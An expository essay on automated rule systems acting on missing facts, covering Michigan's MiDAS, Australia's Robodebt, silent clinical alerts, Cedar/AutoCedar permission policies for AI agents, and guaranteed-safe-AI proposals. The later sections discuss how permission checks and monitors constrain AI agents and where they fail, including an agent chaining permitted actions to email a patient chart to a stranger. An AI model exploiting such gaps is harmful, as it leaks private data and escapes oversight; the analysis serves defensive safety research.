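The plaintiffs also objected to "income spreading", which divides earnings evenly across a period if the weekly amounts are unknown. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of an earlier stage of the case, includes the allegation that this practice produced many false positives, and also mentions a penalty of four times the amount in question.

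The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on a review of about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year. The plaintiffs alleged an error rate above 93%. Neither figure separates errors caused by unanswered questionnaires from those caused by income spreading or other factors. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a separate lawsuit in which about 3,000 people won a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

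The software applied rules that people at the agency had chosen. According to the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's policy director, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". He also testified that he had not reviewed the legality of income spreading. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September, an official at the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that somebody has committed fraud. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations.

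Management therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility for the harm, but the courts did not settle this question. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the remaining claims, because no clearly established law prohibited the forms and appeal procedures used for these four plaintiffs. It did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

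The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. Its welfare agency based benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, compared the two. If a person did not explain a discrepancy or could not find old payslips, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

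Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those six months. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she had no work. It therefore records A$13,000 of undeclared income and issues a demand for repayment.

The yearly total is an incomplete record with many possible completions. In one, the woman earned all her money before January and owes nothing, so a debt is a possible answer but not a certain one. Averaging produces a single completion, in which she earned the same amount every fortnight, and this contradicts what she reported.

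In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging. It later agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal put to ministers did not explain this problem. Before the scheme, officials had often contacted employers for the missing details, but under it the people accused of owing money had to get those details themselves.

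As in Michigan, the computer carried out a rule that officials had chosen. Automation let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone looking at each case. A clerk who averaged one woman's income by hand could have noticed that she had been unemployed for half the year.

### What the absence of a warning can mean

MiDAS and Robodebt produced accusations, so the people affected knew that something had happened. A missing medical alert gives nobody anything to question. When a physician orders a drug and no warning appears, there are at least four possible explanations:

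- The system checked the order and found no problem.
- It lacked a fact that it needed for the check.
- It has no rule for this problem.
- It has a rule, but the rule no longer works.

*Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025) describes an alert for drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. It fires if an earlier heart tracing in the patient's record shows a QTc interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recover between beats, of at least 500 milliseconds. By this rule, neither a patient with a normal tracing nor one who has never had a tracing gets an alert, so the screen looks the same for both. The patient without a tracing may be in more danger because nobody has checked their QTc interval.

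Tests with invented prescriptions show that the absence of a warning doesn't prove a drug order is safe. Patient Safety Solutions' *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (2016) reports results from the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals. In 2015, hospitals' ordering systems failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful drug orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones. These figures are more than ten years old, and they don't show how many failures came from missing rules, missing facts or broken alerts.

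### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to fill in a missing fact is to ask somebody for it. MiDAS did this, and the result shows that asking is not enough. A system also needs a safe rule for when nobody answers, which is to leave the matter undecided until somebody has investigated.

Asking also takes up people's time. Suppose a hospital's prescribers order penicillin 1,000 times a month, 200 of them for patients with a blank allergy field, and ten of those 200 patients are allergic. (These numbers are invented.) If the system asks about every blank allergy field, prescribers have to answer 200 questions to find ten allergies. That may be well worth it for penicillin. But if the system also asks about missing kidney function, weight, pregnancy status and heart tracings, prescribers will face several questions for many orders and may start clicking through them without reading.

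This is alert fatigue, which *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* (2020) defines as a state in which alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians ignore relevant alerts as well as irrelevant ones. Overlapping rules increase the number of alerts, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists alerts with the same trigger conditions among the causes of malfunction.

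Even specific alerts often fail to change a decision. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) reports a pilot trial of alerts about two drugs that prevent blood clots. Clinicians changed the prescription in 83 of 243 cases, or 34.2%. Some of the unchanged prescriptions may have been right, since a clinician may know something that justifies an unusual dose but is not in the rule.

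The program can ask fewer questions by first checking whether the answer could change its recommendation. It can run its rules twice, once with "allergic" and once with "not allergic" in the blank field, and ask only if the recommendations differ. It would not ask before recommending the blood culture, which both kinds of patient need. With several blank fields, it would have to try every combination, but a single recommendation usually depends on only a few fields. This method works only if the rules are right. If R1 had no condition about allergies, both runs would recommend penicillin and the program would not ask.

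A system can also abstain by giving no recommendation when it lacks a fact. This is safe if somebody else then makes the decision in time. Abstaining would have been the right response to an unanswered questionnaire in Michigan, where a delay in finding fraud would have cost the state some money at most. But a delay can be fatal for a patient with a severe infection and an unknown allergy history.

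Stating what the system has checked burdens clinicians less than either. Instead of showing nothing, the prescribing screen could display the message "No heart tracing on file, so this order was not checked for rhythm problems." The clinician can read or ignore the message without clicking. If every order carries five such messages, though, clinicians will soon stop reading them. The system also can't list problems outside its vocabulary, so people must write a general statement of the field it covers. A notice that MYCIN advised only on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis would have warned a physician treating a cholera patient.

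Referring a case to a person helps only if the person has time to review it before anything irreversible happens. People the agency accused through MiDAS could ask it to reconsider, then appeal to a judge, a commission and the state courts, but the finding became final if they did not protest within 30 days. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the agency's backlog reached more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015. Claimants, lawyers and judges had to do the investigative work that the agency had spared its own staff.

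Hospitals can also monitor their rules without taking up clinicians' time, as Wright did with graphs that revealed a lead alert had been missing for more than two years. The graphs show a drop when a rule stops firing, so they cannot reveal a rule that nobody ever wrote.

### Machine-checked permissions

In these cases, rules helped people or government agencies decide what to do. Software developers also use rules to limit what a program may do, and they now apply such limits to AI agents, programs in which a language model operates tools such as an email account or a database. A separate program checks each request against a policy before the tool carries it out. This limit works whatever the model requests, as long as the policy forbids the right things.

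Cedar, a language from Amazon, is one way to write such policies. It refuses every request that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides any permission. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a tool that writes Cedar policies from ordinary English. They designed it for access control in software generally, and Amazon uses the same language to restrict AI agents in a product called AgentCore. The tool works in four steps:

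1. A language model splits the requirements into small conditions and translates each one into Cedar. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects each translation.
2. The program combines the approved conditions into floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. Together they make up the plan.
3. The language model writes a complete policy.
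4. A solver compares the policy with the plan. If they do not match, it returns an example, such as a request that the policy allows and the ceiling excludes. The model then tries again, up to 20 times by default.

For one kind of user, action and resource, let P be the set of requests the policy allows, L the set that the floors require and U the set that the ceilings leave open. The solver checks that

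L ⊆ P ⊆ U

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the requirements list every case in which a request should succeed, L and U are the same set, and the policy must match it exactly. If they do not make clear whether a list is complete, the program asks the reviewer. This puts a completeness statement, like those for databases, into the policy.

In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band through an app. One requirement, "the producer may also download any track", could mean that the producer may download tracks without being in the band, or that a band member must also be the producer to download them. The word "also" suggests the first reading, but the reviewer has to confirm it. The app also needs a way to represent band members. If it labels each of them only "band member", a member of any other band can download the album too. The solver would not detect the error, because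 it would check every rule using that same label.

Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with the same language model writing policies directly. In one test, they used 200 requirements, each with a correct policy. In the other, they checked whether the finished policy made the right decision on each of 316 requests taken from existing documents.

| Result | AutoCedar | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
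| Policies equivalent to the correct one, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests that the policy's vocabulary could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests decided correctly, out of 316 | 268 | 109 |

AutoCedar was clearly better, but its errors matter more for safety than its average performance. In the first test, three runs did not finish, and 19 incorrect policies passed every solver check. The fault was in the plan in all 19 cases, and in 17 of them the plan required the policy to allow a request that the correct policy refuses. About one in twelve finished policies was therefore proved to grant access to somebody who should not have had it. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with human reviewers, who might catch some of these errors. Their requirements were also more explicit than most real documents, so the tool could perform worse in practice.

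The checks also cover only actions that the requirements mention. If the document doesn't mention deleting tracks, Cedar refuses every deletion by default. But if the language model adds a rule that lets fans delete tracks, no check rejects it. An extra check could reject the rule by giving every unmentioned action an empty ceiling. That would be a closed-world assumption about the document, though, and the app might then refuse actions that its author took for granted.

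A policy can also allow an AI agent to take every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent in a hospital may read the charts of patients on its ward and may send email. It could email a patient's chart to a stranger without making a forbidden request. To prevent this, somebody has to foresee the combination, and the system has to track where an email's text came from. Vatsa and colleagues point out that a program that misuses memory may crash, but a user reading somebody else's record is a fault only if a policy forbids it.

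### Proposals for provable safety

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar guarantee for what an AI system does in the physical world. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, as well as Joseph Halpern, who worked on random worlds. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In simplified form, the result could be

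Pr(the outcome violates S | the system runs in W) ≤ ε

where W is the world model, S is the specification and ε is a small probability that people have agreed to accept.

The main objection is that the proof covers only what W and S include. MYCIN's advice on cholera shows how this could cause harm. Suppose W describes bacteria and antibiotics, and S requires that the bacteria be gone in two weeks. A verifier could prove that tetracycline meets this specification, and the patient could still die of fluid loss. A permission system would not have helped either, because tetracycline was an acceptable drug. The harm came from a treatment the program left out, and permissions limit only what a system does.

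Andrew Dickson (2024) extends this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious dangers from AI involve people, organisms and machines that nobody can model completely. He adds that even a good model would need accurate data about the current state of the world, and much of that data cannot be obtained. He does not dispute that proofs work for software and hardware with well-defined behaviour.

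One reply from supporters of provable safety is that the world model does not have to be exact, because it can include a range of possibilities and the proof can cover all of them. If a drug's effect on a patient could be anywhere between two limits, the verifier can approve a dose that is safe for every value in that range. This deals with known uncertainty, but the more possibilities the model includes, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. A system that had to allow for every conceivable drug interaction might never give a drug. The range also has to include the truth, which it can't do for an effect that nobody has thought of.

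Another reply is to start with narrow tasks, where people can list the relevant facts more reliably. A power grid controller needs a model of currents and switches, but not of medicine or politics. This reply seems the most convincing, and engineers already verify parts of such systems. But it means giving up on a guarantee for general-purpose AI, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance.

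Supporters also suggest that a monitor should compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and switch the system to a safe mode if they differ. This would catch some errors that no proof can rule out. In the cholera case, a monitor that measured blood pressure would soon have detected a problem, but one that only counted bacteria would have shown everything going as predicted. The system also needs a safe mode to switch to, and although a power station can shut down, a surgical robot cannot simply stop halfway through an operation.

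Finally, they argue that a proof should be compared with the alternatives. Developers now rely mainly on tests, which cover only a sample of situations and leave many assumptions unstated. The assumptions in a proof are at least written down, so others can examine them and look for what is missing. The AutoCedar results partly support this. Because the solver had excluded other sources of error, Vatsa and colleagues could trace every wrong policy to its plan. But identifying the wrong policies still depended on comparing them with correct ones, which would not exist for a new system.

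Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for research on the proposal, through a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple designed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) address uncertainty in the world model by using a list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. Before the system acts, a guard searches for a reasonably probable theory that predicts serious harm, and blocks the action if it finds one. They prove upper limits on the true probability of harm that hold under certain conditions.

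This is more cautious than relying on the most probable theory, which would fill a blank allergy field with "no allergy". Such a guard would block penicillin if an allergy were at all likely. But the method takes the definition of harm as given, and the proofs assume that the correct theory is on the list. If the vocabulary has no term for fluid loss, the theory that a cholera patient will die of it cannot be on the list.
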